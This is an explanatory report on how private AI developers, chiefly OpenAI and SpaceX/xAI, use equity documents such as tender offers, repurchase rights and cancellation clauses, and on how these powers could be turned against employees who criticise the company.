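# Company power over staff equity as a means of retaliation: tender offers, repurchase rights and board discretion at AI developers

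## How staff own part of a private AI company and why they cannot freely sell

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Several of the best-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, grew as private companies, and they pay staff partly in equity, meaning a share in the ownership of the company. Owners of stock in a listed company can sell it on any trading day, but a holder (here, a current or former worker who owns equity in the company) can sell private equity only when and how the company allows. A holder may therefore have millions of dollars on paper and be unable to use it to pay a tax bill.

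The company also drafts the documents that govern this equity, which may let it cancel a holder's equity, buy it back cheaply or leave the holder out of a sale. A company could use such a power against someone who criticises it in public, and staff who know this may keep quiet even if the company never uses it.

### What staff receive

The oldest form of staff equity is the option, a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets on the grant date. If that price is $2 and the share is later worth $10, the holder can still buy it for $2. US tax rules penalise options priced below the share's fair market value on the grant date, so private companies have their ordinary shares appraised. The result is called a 409A valuation, after the tax rule.

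A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to hand over a share once the holder has met certain conditions. The holder pays nothing for the share, but its value counts as taxable pay, so staff may owe tax before they can sell anything. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes this problem at companies that stay private for years. Some companies avoid it by also requiring a liquidity event before they hand over shares. A liquidity event is any occasion when holders can turn equity into cash, such as an acquisition or a stock market listing.

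OpenAI formerly granted profit participation units (PPUs) instead. A PPU was a unit in a limited liability company (LLC) that carried a share of future profits. An LLC has members instead of shareholders, and a contract called the LLC operating agreement sets their rights and the powers of whoever manages the company. Members depend far more on the wording of this agreement than shareholders in a corporation do, because corporation law gives shareholders some protections. For instance, an agreement may turn a member who leaves into an assignee, who keeps an economic interest but loses the rights of a member.

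Staff earn all these forms of equity gradually through vesting, which depends on length of service or other conditions. Someone who leaves three years into a grant that vests evenly over four has earned three quarters of it and normally loses the rest. Few people would call that loss a punishment, since the employee never did the work. Vested equity, by contrast, is pay for work already done, but other clauses may still give the company rights over it.

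### The documents behind a grant

Those clauses can sit in any of several documents, which the holder meets at different times:

- The employment contract or offer letter, in which the company sets the salary and usually promises a grant of a certain size.
- The grant notice, with the number of options or units, the vesting schedule and any price.
- The equity plan, a set of general rules for all grants. It often contains the definition of cause (misconduct that triggers worse terms for the holder) and names the body that decides disputes.
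- The charter and bylaws of a corporation, or the operating agreement of an LLC. These bind owners generally, and a new recruit may never have read them.
- The tender offer papers, which appear only when the company organises a sale.
- The exit papers, which may include a general release (a signed waiver of legal claims against the company) and a promise not to criticise it.

Holders can easily miss a clause among so many documents. SpaceX, the rocket company, reserved the right to bar staff from share sales if they had acted dishonestly. A former employee told TechCrunch in 2024 that people often did not know about this condition when they signed up on the platform that manages their equity.

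### Why a sale needs the company's consent

Many US companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 202 of the *General Corporation Law* gives them wide freedom to restrict transfers of their shares. A company may require its consent to any sale, demand the first chance to buy (a right of first refusal), or oblige a holder to sell shares to it. It may also bar particular people or classes of people from owning its shares, provided the choice is not "manifestly unreasonable".

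The same section protects holders in two ways. A restriction binds only people who actually know of it, unless the company notes it conspicuously on the share certificate or in the notice that replaces a certificate. A restriction that the company adopts later does not bind shares it has already issued, unless their holders voted for it or are parties to an agreement. The exception for agreements is a large one, because a holder who signs new papers to take part in a sale may be agreeing to terms that the company could not otherwise have imposed on old shares.

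Most start-ups require board approval for transfers of common stock, the class that staff usually hold, and often have a right of first refusal as well, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). OpenAI (2025) treats any transfer without its written consent as void and counts a pledge as a transfer, so holders also need consent to use their equity as security for a loan. It also warned that unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", so a holder who breaks the rule could lose the equity itself. While still private, Anthropic (2026) likewise warned that its bylaws made any transfer without board approval void. Outside buyers are at risk too, because someone who acquires shares in breach of a valid restriction gets no title to them, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials.

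A company has less control over whether staff can sell their shares once it is listed. Anthropic's common stock had no public market before the offering described in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, and from the first day directors, officers, and current and former staff, except founders, could sell up to 315 million of them. Lock-up agreements, in which owners promise not to sell for a time after a listing, bar the sale of most of the remaining shares until set dates. OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing papers in June 2026. It was still private when it completed another share sale for current and former staff that summer, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*.

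### How a tender offer works

Until a company goes public, staff can turn their equity into cash mainly through a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company or chosen investors buy equity from eligible holders at a set price within a set period. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes the terms of one such offer, OpenAI's tender of December 2024, in some detail.

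The company first decides who will buy. Buyers are usually outside investors, but companies are increasingly buying the shares themselves, according to *Tender Offers*, a guide by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, whose attorneys have worked on more than 250 private tenders in five years. OpenAI's buyer was the Japanese group SoftBank, which agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. The board or one of its committees must authorise the offer. It must also check whether existing investors have consent or first-refusal rights that could interfere with the offer, according to Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*.

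Tender offers also limit who may sell. Companies often require current staff to have served at least two years. They treat former staff separately and sometimes let them sell everything, since this removes them from the list of owners. When OpenAI had over 2,000 employees, it invited about 400 people to sell, all of whom had received RSUs more than two years earlier. When Anthropic prepared a tender in February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described it as open to "some employees".

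The price in a tender offer normally follows the company's latest funding round. Common stock often sells for 5 to 20 per cent less than investors paid for preferred stock, which carries better rights. SoftBank paid $210 a share for OpenAI stock, in line with the company's funding round two months earlier. The tender price is almost always higher than the 409A valuation, so the same share can have two official values.

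There is also a cap on how much each person can sell. Gunderson Dettmer gives 20 per cent of vested shares as a common figure, which leaves staff with enough equity to care about the company's future. OpenAI instead set its cap at $10 million a person. By October 2025 it had raised this to $30 million while keeping a two-year holding rule, according to the Chinese technology outlet 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026).

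Holders then have a limited time to decide. US rules require an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. In April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, cut this minimum to 10 for certain offers, including some by private companies, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Issues Exemptive Relief Permitting 10 Business Day Tender Offers* (2026). A private company qualifies only if it or a wholly owned subsidiary is the buyer and pays a fixed price in cash.

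If holders offer more stock than the buyer wants, the company applies a cutback, which reduces how much they can sell. OpenAI said $2 billion of stock was eligible for sale, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If everyone had offered the maximum, an equal cutback would have let each person sell 80 per cent of their offer. OpenAI instead gave priority to current staff. Each of them could sell up to the full $10 million, while each former employee was guaranteed only $2 million, so only former staff would have had their sales cut.

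A listed company could not have done this, because in a public tender the buyer must invite every holder of the class of shares, pay all of them the highest price it pays anyone, and cut everyone back in proportion if too many shares are offered. McKinnon explains in *Ask a MoFo* that none of these rules binds a private company. The rules that still apply are mostly a ban on fraud and a duty to disclose. Gunderson Dettmer advises companies that they may have to defend their criteria to anyone in the eligible group, but that does little to help a holder outside it.

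### Four ways to hurt a holder

The most severe power is cancellation, or forfeiture, in which the holder loses equity without payment. A purchase for nothing has the same effect, and documents that TechCrunch saw allowed SpaceX to take back the stock of anyone it fired for cause at $0 a share. Dismissal ends future pay and further vesting, but cancellation takes pay that the holder has already earned, and it can reach someone who left long ago. The company also does not have to sue and prove a claim before it collects. It can cancel the equity first and leave the holder to go to court.

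A company may instead buy the equity back at a low price if it has a repurchase right, which lets it buy whether or not the holder wants to sell (LLC agreements often call this redemption). SpaceX had such a right over vested shares for six months after anyone left, whatever the reason. Under those terms, dismissal would not by itself take a holder's shares, but it would let the company buy them. The holder's loss depends on the price. Gunderson Dettmer gives a hypothetical example of a company that pays $10 a share in a tender while valuing the same stock at $2 for tax purposes. If that company could buy out a critic at the tax value, the critic would get a fifth of what colleagues received and miss any later rise. Because the holder is paid, the purchase can look routine, unlike a lawsuit.

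A holder who is excluded from a sale keeps every share but cannot sell any. Exclusion can be harder to notice than losing a job or facing a lawsuit, because the holder may simply receive no invitation. How much the holder loses depends on when the next chance to sell comes. One former SpaceX employee told TechCrunch that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time", even though staff had already paid tax on them. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, but nobody could have counted on that two years earlier.

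The mildest measure, and probably the hardest to detect, is to let the holder sell on worse terms, with a later date, a lower cap, or low priority when sales are cut back. Before December 2024, OpenAI's tender offers made it harder for former staff to take part and penalised those who joined competitors. A holder treated this way still gets some money and has no dismissal or lawsuit to point to. The holder can see the loss only by comparing their sale with what others were able to sell, which they may not know.

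Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting these powers. One is to avoid having to report like a public company, which a private company above a certain size must do once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, wealthy or professional ones). According to Cooley GO, staff who received shares through a compensation plan generally do not count toward these limits, but outsiders who bought from them presumably would. Companies also want to keep sale prices from raising the tax valuation used to price new options, to keep shares away from competitors, and to recover equity from someone who has committed fraud.

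### Retaliation and the Right to Warn letter

Retaliation means treating someone worse because they criticised the company or reported a concern. Showing it requires evidence of both the worse treatment and the motive. A latent lever is a contractual power that a company could use to punish a critic, whether or not it has ever done so. Anyone with the documents can find one. A fraud clause of the kind just mentioned becomes a latent lever if the board can decide what counts as misconduct in its sole discretion, without having to give reasons or weigh the holder's interests.

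AI company staff raised this worry publicly in June 2024. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked developers of advanced AI to accept four principles. The first is that a company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The others cover an anonymous channel for raising concerns, a culture of open criticism, and protection for people who disclose confidential information after other routes have failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it deals with illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

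Thirteen people signed the letter, and Time counted eleven of them as current or former OpenAI staff. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo signed by name, although OpenAI had at first put conditions on his equity, according to OnLabor. The letter is good evidence that some insiders feared retaliation, but it does not document a case of a company retaliating.

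The word "hindering" is broader than "cancelling". A company hinders a critic's vested benefit if it leaves them out of a tender or sets them a lower cap, even if they still own every share. However, the principle does not protect unvested equity, or people who criticise the company about something other than risk.

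## What OpenAI's 2023 equity agreement allowed, clause by clause

A single contract governing OpenAI's staff units allowed every kind of harm described above, from cancelling units to quietly leaving a holder out of the next sale. It was the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the Delaware company through which staff hoped to share in OpenAI's profits. Former employees gave the agreement to Vox in May 2024. OpenAI has since promised not to cancel vested units, according to Bloomberg (2024), and not to force redemptions at fair market value, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

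### The company, its manager and its members

Staff held units in Aestas Management Company, which owned Aestas. Aestas in turn owned part of the holding company above OpenAI's operating business. In *OpenAI corporate structure*, Domdomegg pieced this chain together from court papers and regulatory filings. In its answer to a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that Aestas dated from September 2018 and the Management Company from February 2023, two months before the agreement.

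Under this two-company structure, staff were not themselves members of Aestas, but the agreement's main clauses applied to them on a "Look Through Basis". This let the company treat the person behind a block of Management Company units as if that person were the member. Under section 7.3(e), it could remove one employee's portion without affecting anyone else's.

A manager, OpenAI GP, ran Aestas and would in practice have exercised any power that a clause gives to "the Company". The OpenAI nonprofit directly controlled the manager, according to OpenAI's *Schedule R (Form 990)*, part of its tax filing for 2021. It still wholly owned the manager in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The for-profit business has since become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.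 OpenAI GP is now a subsidiary of that corporation.

Sam Altman, as chief executive of OpenAI GP, signed the agreement once for the manager and twice for the members. He could sign for the members because OpenAI GP was authorized to sign for them, and the agreement also gave OpenAI GP powers it could use against them.

The public copy is a partial scan containing the cover, the end of section 6.14, sections 7.1 to 7.9 and the signature page. It lacks the definitions of Cause and Fair Market Value; section 6.9, which restricted how members used and disclosed information; and section 10.29, which set out how the look-through worked. The Management Company's own agreement, a separate document, could have added to these powers or limited them. An auditor would ask for all of this before reaching a firm view. The scan shows who decided what, and by what standard, but leaves some of the triggers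 and the buyout price uncertain.

### Consent to sell, and removal from membership

Section 7.2(a) barred members from transferring any part of their interest, directly or indirectly, without the company's prior consent. It set no test for giving or refusing that consent. Members had to pay the company's reasonable legal expenses for any transfer they proposed. A transfer that met all the other requirements normally took effect only at the end of the fiscal year.

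The company could not remove a member for just any reason. Section 7.3(a) confined it to the grounds in the rest of section 7.3, and 7.3(b) listed six on which it could require a member to withdraw, wholly or in part:

1. Neither the member nor the member's family affiliates still worked for OpenAI.
2. The company determined in good faith that the member's "continued undiminished membership" would be "materially adverse" to the company or its affiliates, or Cause existed.
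3. The member had used or disclosed information in breach of section 6.9.
4. The membership would break the law or create serious legal, tax or regulatory burdens.
5. The member had joined in breach of the transfer rules, or had breached certain formal assurances to the company.
6. More than ten people (or a higher number the company had agreed to) stood behind the member as beneficial owners.

Ground (1) required no fault and no judgement about harm, so it applied to almost anyone who left. Critics had more to fear from ground (2), since a company can easily believe that a well-informed critic is damaging it. The good-faith test gave them some protection because, on an ordinary reading, the company had to honestly believe in the harm, though it did not have to be right. The grammar leaves it unclear whether this test also covered a finding of Cause or whether Cause had to exist in fact.

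The test was whether the person's continued *membership* would harm the company, so a critic could have argued that an article about poor safety testing does the same damage whether or not its writer owns units. The company could have replied that it should not have to share profits with someone working against it, or that removing the writer would deter others, although the second reply comes close to admitting retaliation.

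The agreement's cover page puts OpenAI's mission of safe and beneficial AI ahead of any duty to make a profit, so someone warning about danger could claim to be serving the company's interests as the agreement described them. But the company would judge that claim first, and nothing in sections 7.1 to 7.9 provided for independent review of its decision.

Only ground (4) came with a procedure. The company had to use reasonable discretion, take advice from counsel, consult the member about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it, though it never had to allow more than 30 days. It therefore had to give a warning and perhaps a month to a member whose stake created a tax problem, but not to a member it considered harmful.

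Removal did not in itself take away vested units. Under section 7.4, the member became an assignee and had no right to any payment for the change. In 2024 this happened routinely to departing employees, and no finding of wrongdoing was required. In a departure letter for people who had resigned, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the manager "hereby deems you a 'Withdrawn Member'" from the last day of employment, regardless of any contrary terms in the equity agreements.

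### Cancellation without a release

Section 7.5 began with ordinary vesting terms. A quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years, and a member who withdrew lost any unvested units. Clauses (c) and (d) went much further by covering all the holder's units, including vested ones.

Under 7.5(c), a withdrawn member had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company and the other members. Anyone who missed the deadline lost all their units, effective the day of withdrawal, and had to return any distributions (payments of profit to owners) received since then. Even when a member died, the estate had to sign within the same 60 days or lose the units.

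Cancellation for missing the deadline was automatic. The company had discretion over the content of the release, which had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". This clause did not include the word "reasonably", unlike section 7.1(b), which required transfer papers to be only "reasonably satisfactory" to the company. The release clause did protect a few of the member's rights, including indemnification (the company's promise to cover certain legal costs and losses) and claims about anything that happened after the withdrawal.

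The general release that OpenAI used in 2024 waived the right to sue over past events, as someone reading 7.5(c) on joining would probably have expected, but it also restricted what people could say in future. Paragraph 14, which had no end date, barred disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party if they were made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Paragraph 10 made the terms of the release confidential. In return for signing, leavers kept their vested units, which they had already earned. The release preserved their right to file charges with government agencies and take part in those agencies' investigations.

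A holder could have argued that a promise of silence is not a "release of claims", and that signing a waiver without one would have satisfied 7.5(c). The company would have answered that only a release it found acceptable counted. Few people would want to test the holder's argument with all their vested equity at stake.

The deadlines also worked against the holder. The departure letter gave holders 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void unless they signed it within seven. A holder who still wanted to sign after that would have needed OpenAI to reissue it. The letter took the 60-day rule from section 4 of the holder's unit grant agreements, so removing the condition from the operating agreement alone would have left it in force in the grants.

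### Cancellation as a penalty

Section 7.5(d) gave the company a second way to cancel vested units, even if the holder had signed a release. If the company had removed someone under grounds (2), (5) or (6) of 7.3(b), it could cancel all their units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company". It would treat the removal as if it had happened immediately after the conduct that led to it, and the holder had to return any distributions received since then.

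This clause was narrower than Vox's description of it as covering any employee whom the company terminated. Neither dismissal alone nor removal under ground (1), for no longer working at OpenAI, triggered it. But the company chose which ground to use, and ground (2) was loose enough that the narrower wording might not have helped a critic much.

Oddly, misuse of information, ground (3), did not by itself allow cancellation under 7.5(d), though it is fairly specific conduct, while the vaguer finding that someone's membership was "materially adverse" did. A company worried about leaks could still have used 7.5(d) by treating a leak as materially adverse or, depending on the missing definition, as Cause.

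### What an assignee could see, and when the company could buy

Assignees kept the right to profits and distributions but lost any vote and, under 7.8(d), nearly all access to information. The one exception was that once a year, at their own expense, they could have a national or regional accounting firm review the company's financial statements to check whether they had received all the distributions due to them. The firm could tell them only whether they had received the full amount.

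Clause 7.8(g) let the company redeem any assignee's interest for cash equal to its Fair Market Value "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". The company did not have to give a reason or notice, and the holder need not have done anything wrong. The company could also arrange a sale to someone else instead of buying the interest itself. A holder who suspected that the price was too low could not have the accountants check it, because their role was limited to distributions.

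It is unclear how section 7.8(g) applied to ordinary staff. Sections 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 7.5 each end with a paragraph applying them on a look-through basis to people who held units in the Management Company, but section 7.8 has no such paragraph. The missing section 10.29 or the Management Company's agreement may have extended it to them. OpenAI seems to have treated the power as real, since its promise not to use it covered provisions in "employee equity documents", according to CNBC.

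Section 7.9, on tender offers, provided that vested units "may be eligible" for sale through matching units in the Management Company, in transactions that the manager organised or approved. The manager decided how many units holders could sell, when and at what price, and which holders and buyers could take part. The clause set no standard for these decisions and did not require the manager to treat similar holders alike. The manager could therefore exclude a holder entirely or, less severely, give them a later sale date or a lower cap.

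Under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees with vested units would also be ineligible for future tender offers if they did not sign the release, and participants had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*.

### A critic with 1,000 vested units

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI on 1 March with 1,000 vested units and in June publishes an article criticising the company's safety testing. The agreement and the 2024 release gave the company six ways to hurt the engineer financially.

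| Route | Source of the power | Who decides | Standard | Notice or chance to cure | Effect on the 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptable release | 7.5(c) | Company | Release must be "acceptable to the Company" | 60 days to sign; no separate warning required | Cancelled from the day of withdrawal |
| Breach of a signed release | General release, paragraph 11 | Arbitrator | OpenAI must establish the breach | Arbitration, but no chance to cure | OpenAI can recover them, plus legal costs |
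| Removal as harmful, then cancellation | 7.3(b)(2), then 7.5(d) | Company, at both steps | Good faith, then sole and absolute discretion | None | Cancelled from the date of the conduct |
| Forced redemption | 7.8(g) | Company | Sole and absolute discretion | None | Replaced with cash at Fair Market Value |
| Exclusion from a tender offer | 7.9 | Manager | None stated | None | Kept, but the holder cannot sell in that offer |
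| Refusal of a private sale | 7.2(a) | Company | None stated | None | Kept, but the holder cannot sell privately |

The 60 days for signing the release run out on 30 April. If the engineer refused to sign, all 1,000 units are gone before the article appears, and the company has nothing left to threaten. The pressure in that case came earlier, when the engineer had to choose between keeping the units and being free to write the article.

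If the engineer signed, the article may breach the promise not to disparage OpenAI. Paragraph 11 would then let OpenAI recover the units, but OpenAI would first have to establish the breach, and the release sent disputes to arbitration in San Francisco. This is the only route in which someone outside the company decides before the engineer loses anything. The engineer could argue, for instance, that the article was not calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation.

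Suppose instead that the engineer signed a release with no promise of silence. The article breaks no agreement, but the company could still redeem all 1,000 units the day after publication. Leaving ended the engineer's membership, so 7.4 made the engineer an assignee on 1 March, and the company may redeem any assignee's interest whenever it likes. It could easily justify each step on its own, without having to mention the article or find that anyone was harmed.

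The company could also exclude the engineer from the next tender offer. If it refused consent to a private sale as well, 7.2(a) and 7.9 together would leave the engineer with no buyer for the 1,000 units.

It is less clear whether the company could use its harshest power, 7.5(d), after the engineer had left. Section 7.3(b) allowed it to remove a "Member", and the engineer had stopped being one on 1 March for an unrelated reason. The engineer could therefore argue that there was no longer a member to remove. The company could respond that 7.8(e) bound assignees to all the terms of the agreement that benefited the company, including the removal power. The engineer's reading is more natural, but it would be risky to rely on with all 1,000 units at stake.

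The company has a much clearer route if the engineer publishes the article while still employed. Suppose the engineer publishes it on 1 February, receives a $5,000 distribution on 15 February and resigns on 1 March. The company could remove the engineer under ground (2) instead of ground (1), then use 7.5(d) to cancel the units as of 1 February and demand the $5,000 back. It would not have to wait for the resignation, because ground (2) also applied to current staff. The good-faith test applied only to the finding that justified removal, and nothing in the clause required the penalty to be proportionate to the harm.

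The routes also differ in what they require of the company. Cancellation under 7.5(d) requires no cash, but the company must make a finding, which the engineer could challenge as dishonest. Redemption requires cash but no finding. Leaving the engineer out of a tender offer requires neither, so a company that wanted to punish someone quietly would probably try that first.

### Which powers had a tax or securities purpose

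Several of these clauses did things that a company like Aestas has to do. Section 7.1(c) voided any transfer or admission that would have one of nine consequences, including forcing the company to register its units with the SEC, taking it past 2,000 holders of record, bringing its assets under pension rules, and making it a "publicly traded partnership", which US tax law generally taxes as a corporation. An outsider could check each of these triggers, and none depends on a holder's opinions.

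The same concerns explain grounds (4), (5) and (6) for removal. They also explain part of 7.2 and 7.9, because too much trading in the units could have created the partnership tax problem. The manager had good reason to control when units were sold and how many. It might also have needed to keep out a buyer who would trigger a reporting duty. None of this required a power to choose among existing holders on whatever basis it liked.

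Ground (2) is harder to defend as written. Companies have good reason to want to remove an owner who has committed fraud, but the clause already covered that under Cause. The "materially adverse" test added anything else the company honestly thought harmful. Combined with 7.5(d), it could make people lose everything they had earned.

The release requirement also had an ordinary purpose, since companies like to settle possible claims when someone leaves. But the agreement let the company write the release's terms and made holders who refused them forfeit their vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

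Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over repurchases of their equity. A company may want to simplify its list of owners, or to stop former staff from holding a growing share of it. That explains why the agreement had a redemption clause, 7.8(g), but not why the clause had no trigger, no notice period and no stated way of disputing the price. The same drafters could write a more limited power, as they did with the regulatory ground in 7.3(b)(4), which included a reason, a consultation and time to respond.

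### Why $0 worried holders

The price in 7.8(g) also worried former employees. They told CNBC that whenever they received a grant of units, they had to send the US tax authority a document stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. When they then found that the company could buy them out at "Fair Market Value", some asked whether they could lose their units for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

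The $0 figure has an innocent explanation, which is that a profit participation unit carried a share of future profits, and none existed on the day of the grant. Suppose OpenAI was worth $20 billion that day and 1,000 units carried one millionth of any growth above that figure. If the company had sold everything and closed that afternoon, the holder would have received nothing. US tax practice commonly values such a right at zero at the time of the grant, so staff don't owe tax on money they may never receive.

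That value rises from zero as OpenAI's valuation grows. If OpenAI later reached $80 billion, roughly its valuation when CNBC reported these fears, the growth would be $60 billion and the holder's millionth would be worth $60,000. Section 7.8(g) set the price at the Fair Market Value "of such interest" and allowed redemption at any time, which most naturally means the value at the time of redemption. The clause does not mention the grant date. By contrast, 7.5(c) and 7.5(d) did specify an earlier date. When a holder had to return distributed property, they valued it "as of the time of distribution". The fear of a $0 buyout therefore does not follow from the public text.

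A low price was a more realistic danger. The agreement defines Fair Market Value, but the definition is in the missing pages. It might have let the manager choose the valuation, or allowed a discount because the units were hard to sell. It might also have used a tax appraisal, in which case the holder could have received far less than colleagues who sold in a tender offer.

Even a generous definition would not have protected the holder from bad timing, because the company chose the date. Domdomegg quotes OpenAI's statement that after its 2025 recapitalisation the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. At that value the same 1,000 units would be worth $480,000, leaving aside dilution by new investors and the cap that OpenAI then placed on returns. If the company had bought out the holder in mid-2024 for a fair $60,000,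 the holder would have missed the other $420,000.

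## Equity plans at other AI developers and private technology companies

OpenAI's agreement governed units in an LLC, but such terms are not peculiar to LLCs. SpaceX, a corporation that pays staff in ordinary shares, can take back vested shares without payment if the company itself finds misconduct. Its *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* and standard agreements for options and stock awards, which it published in 2026 with its listing papers, give it this power. The plan is the fullest text to compare with OpenAI's agreement.

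### Which rules apply to staff at xAI

SpaceX became a developer of large AI models by buying xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) dates the deal to 2 February 2026, four months before SpaceX listed on 12 June.

Under the merger agreement, SpaceX took over xAI's options and unvested RSUs on their existing terms and exchanged each xAI share for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Staff with vested equity could instead take cash at $75.46 a share, minus the exercise price for options.

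Awards that xAI made before the merger therefore still depend on older plans. SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement*, which registers stock for staff plans, lists three of these older plans separately from SpaceX's own: a 2025 plan from xAI Holdings, a 2023 plan from xAI, and a 2023 plan from X Holdings, the former parent of the social network X. SpaceX's plan also covers employees of its majority-owned subsidiaries, so xAI staff are eligible for new grants under it and could hold equity under two sets of rules.

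The older plans may not match SpaceX's. X Holdings' *2023 Equity Incentive Plan* opens with almost the same statement of purpose as SpaceX's, which suggests a shared template, but xAI's *Amended and Restated X.AI Corp. 2023 Equity Incentive Plan* opens differently. The merger agreement shows that xAI had only one director at the time, so any power an xAI plan gave to "the board" would have rested with one person.

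### What SpaceX's board can decide

Section 2(b) of SpaceX's plan lets the board choose who receives awards and on what terms, which "need not be identical" for each person. The board also interprets the plan and settles "all controversies" about it. It can correct any defect or inconsistency in the plan or in a holder's own agreement, in whatever way it considers necessary or expedient. Much of this is routine, since someone has to be able to fix errors such as a mistyped vesting date.

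The power to amend awards is more worrying. Under 2(b)(viii), the board may amend "any one or more" of them, so it can change the terms for a single holder. A holder must consent in writing to any change that impairs their rights, with a few exceptions for tax and legal compliance. However, the board in effect decides whether it needs that consent, because the same clause treats the holder's rights as unimpaired if the board determines, in its sole discretion, that the amendment "taken as a whole, does not materially impair" them.

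Suppose the board cuts the time that departing employees normally have to exercise their options from 60 days to 30, and in the same amendment gives them more ways to pay. An employee who cannot raise the money in 30 days could lose options worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The board could still conclude that the amendment does no material harm overall, in which case it would not need anyone's signature.

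The standard option agreement is stricter, since it requires written consent to any amendment that adversely affects the holder, but the plan prevails where the two conflict. People who already own shares have a better argument, because the plan defines an equity award as a right to *receive* stock. A power to amend awards arguably does not extend to stock already received.

Section 2(e) of SpaceX's plan makes the board's good-faith decisions "final, binding and conclusive on all persons" and bars anyone from reviewing them. On an ordinary reading, a holder could still try to show that the board acted dishonestly, but not merely that it was wrong. Section 13 sends claims against the company to binding arbitration under an agreement that waives class actions, so holders with the same complaint would probably have to bring it individually. The public pages of OpenAI's agreement merely failed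 to provide for an independent review, whereas SpaceX's plan rules one out.

SpaceX kept both clauses when it rewrote the plan for its listing. Its *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* gives day-to-day power to the board's Compensation and Nominating Committee, though the board can still act alongside it.

Two other provisions would let the company treat one holder worse than another without alleging misconduct. If another company buys SpaceX, section 9(c) of the 2024 plan allows the board to cancel any unexercised part of an award without payment, even if it has vested. The board need not treat all holders alike, so it could pay one person for their options and cancel another's. Holders can protect themselves by exercising in time, if they can afford to, but under section 7(c) the company has no duty to warn them that an award is about to end.

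The second provision concerns stock award units, SpaceX's version of RSUs. When a unit vests, the company can choose to deliver a share or pay the share's fair market value in cash. Many holders would welcome cash to pay their tax, but the company can also give cash to a holder who wants the share because they expect it to rise.

### Cause and the $0 price

The award agreements gave SpaceX a six-month right to repurchase all shares that staff obtained under the 2024 plan. The price was fair market value, or nothing if SpaceX had terminated the holder's service for Cause.

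The plan defines fair market value as the value the board sets in compliance with the 409A tax rules, so even a holder who left on good terms might have received much less than the tender price. The public copy of OpenAI's agreement is missing its definition of the term.

Unless the holder has another written agreement that defines Cause, the plan lists six grounds:

1. committing a felony, or any crime involving fraud, dishonesty or moral turpitude;
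2. attempting or taking part in "a fraud or act of dishonesty against the Company";
3. intentionally and materially breaching a contract with the company or a statutory duty to it;
4. using or disclosing the company's confidential information without authorisation;
5. materially violating, or wilfully disregarding, any company policy;
6. gross misconduct.

Ground (4) is the most obvious threat to a whistleblower. It applies even if the disclosure is minor and harmless, and the plan and award agreements contain no exception for reports to a regulator, though the holder's separate confidentiality agreement might. An engineer who criticises SpaceX without revealing anything confidential would be safer, but ground (5) applies to "any Company policy", which SpaceX writes itself. A rule against speaking to the press without permission would bring an unapproved interview within the definition.

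SpaceX decides "in its sole discretion" whether a termination was for Cause. This limits the company less than the standard in OpenAI's agreement, which required a good-faith determination that someone's membership was harmful. But OpenAI's term, "materially adverse" membership, could mean almost anything. SpaceX has to connect its decision to one of the six grounds, so a holder there would at least know what conduct to avoid.

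It is unclear whether SpaceX could apply the $0 price to someone who had resigned. The award agreements use "termination" for departures of every kind, and the definition of Cause sets no deadline for the company to find that Cause existed. SpaceX might therefore try to reclassify a resignation as a termination for Cause after reading the former employee's article. The former employee could reply that the company cannot terminate someone for Cause after they have already left, which is the more natural reading of the wording.

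For example, an engineer with 1,000 shares and 1,000 vested options at an exercise price of $100 could lose $900,000 before tax if SpaceX finds Cause when its fair market value is $500 a share. If SpaceX dismisses the engineer without Cause, it can buy the shares but has to pay $500,000 for them, and the engineer has 60 days to exercise the options, paying $100,000 for stock worth $500,000. If SpaceX finds Cause, it can take the shares for nothing and the options end the same day, leaving the engineer with $0.

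The engineer would have one good argument against losing the shares for $0. Section 8(l) of the plan sets the repurchase price of vested shares at fair market value and makes no exception for Cause. The $0 price appears only in the award agreements, which provide that the plan prevails in a conflict. SpaceX could point out that 8(l) also leaves "the terms of any repurchase right" to the award agreement. But 8(l) expressly lets the board vary a waiting period and includes no similar wording about the price. The engineer has the better reading, under which the shares would bring the full $500,000, but the board has power to correct inconsistencies, and section 2(e) would protect its decision if it acted in good faith.

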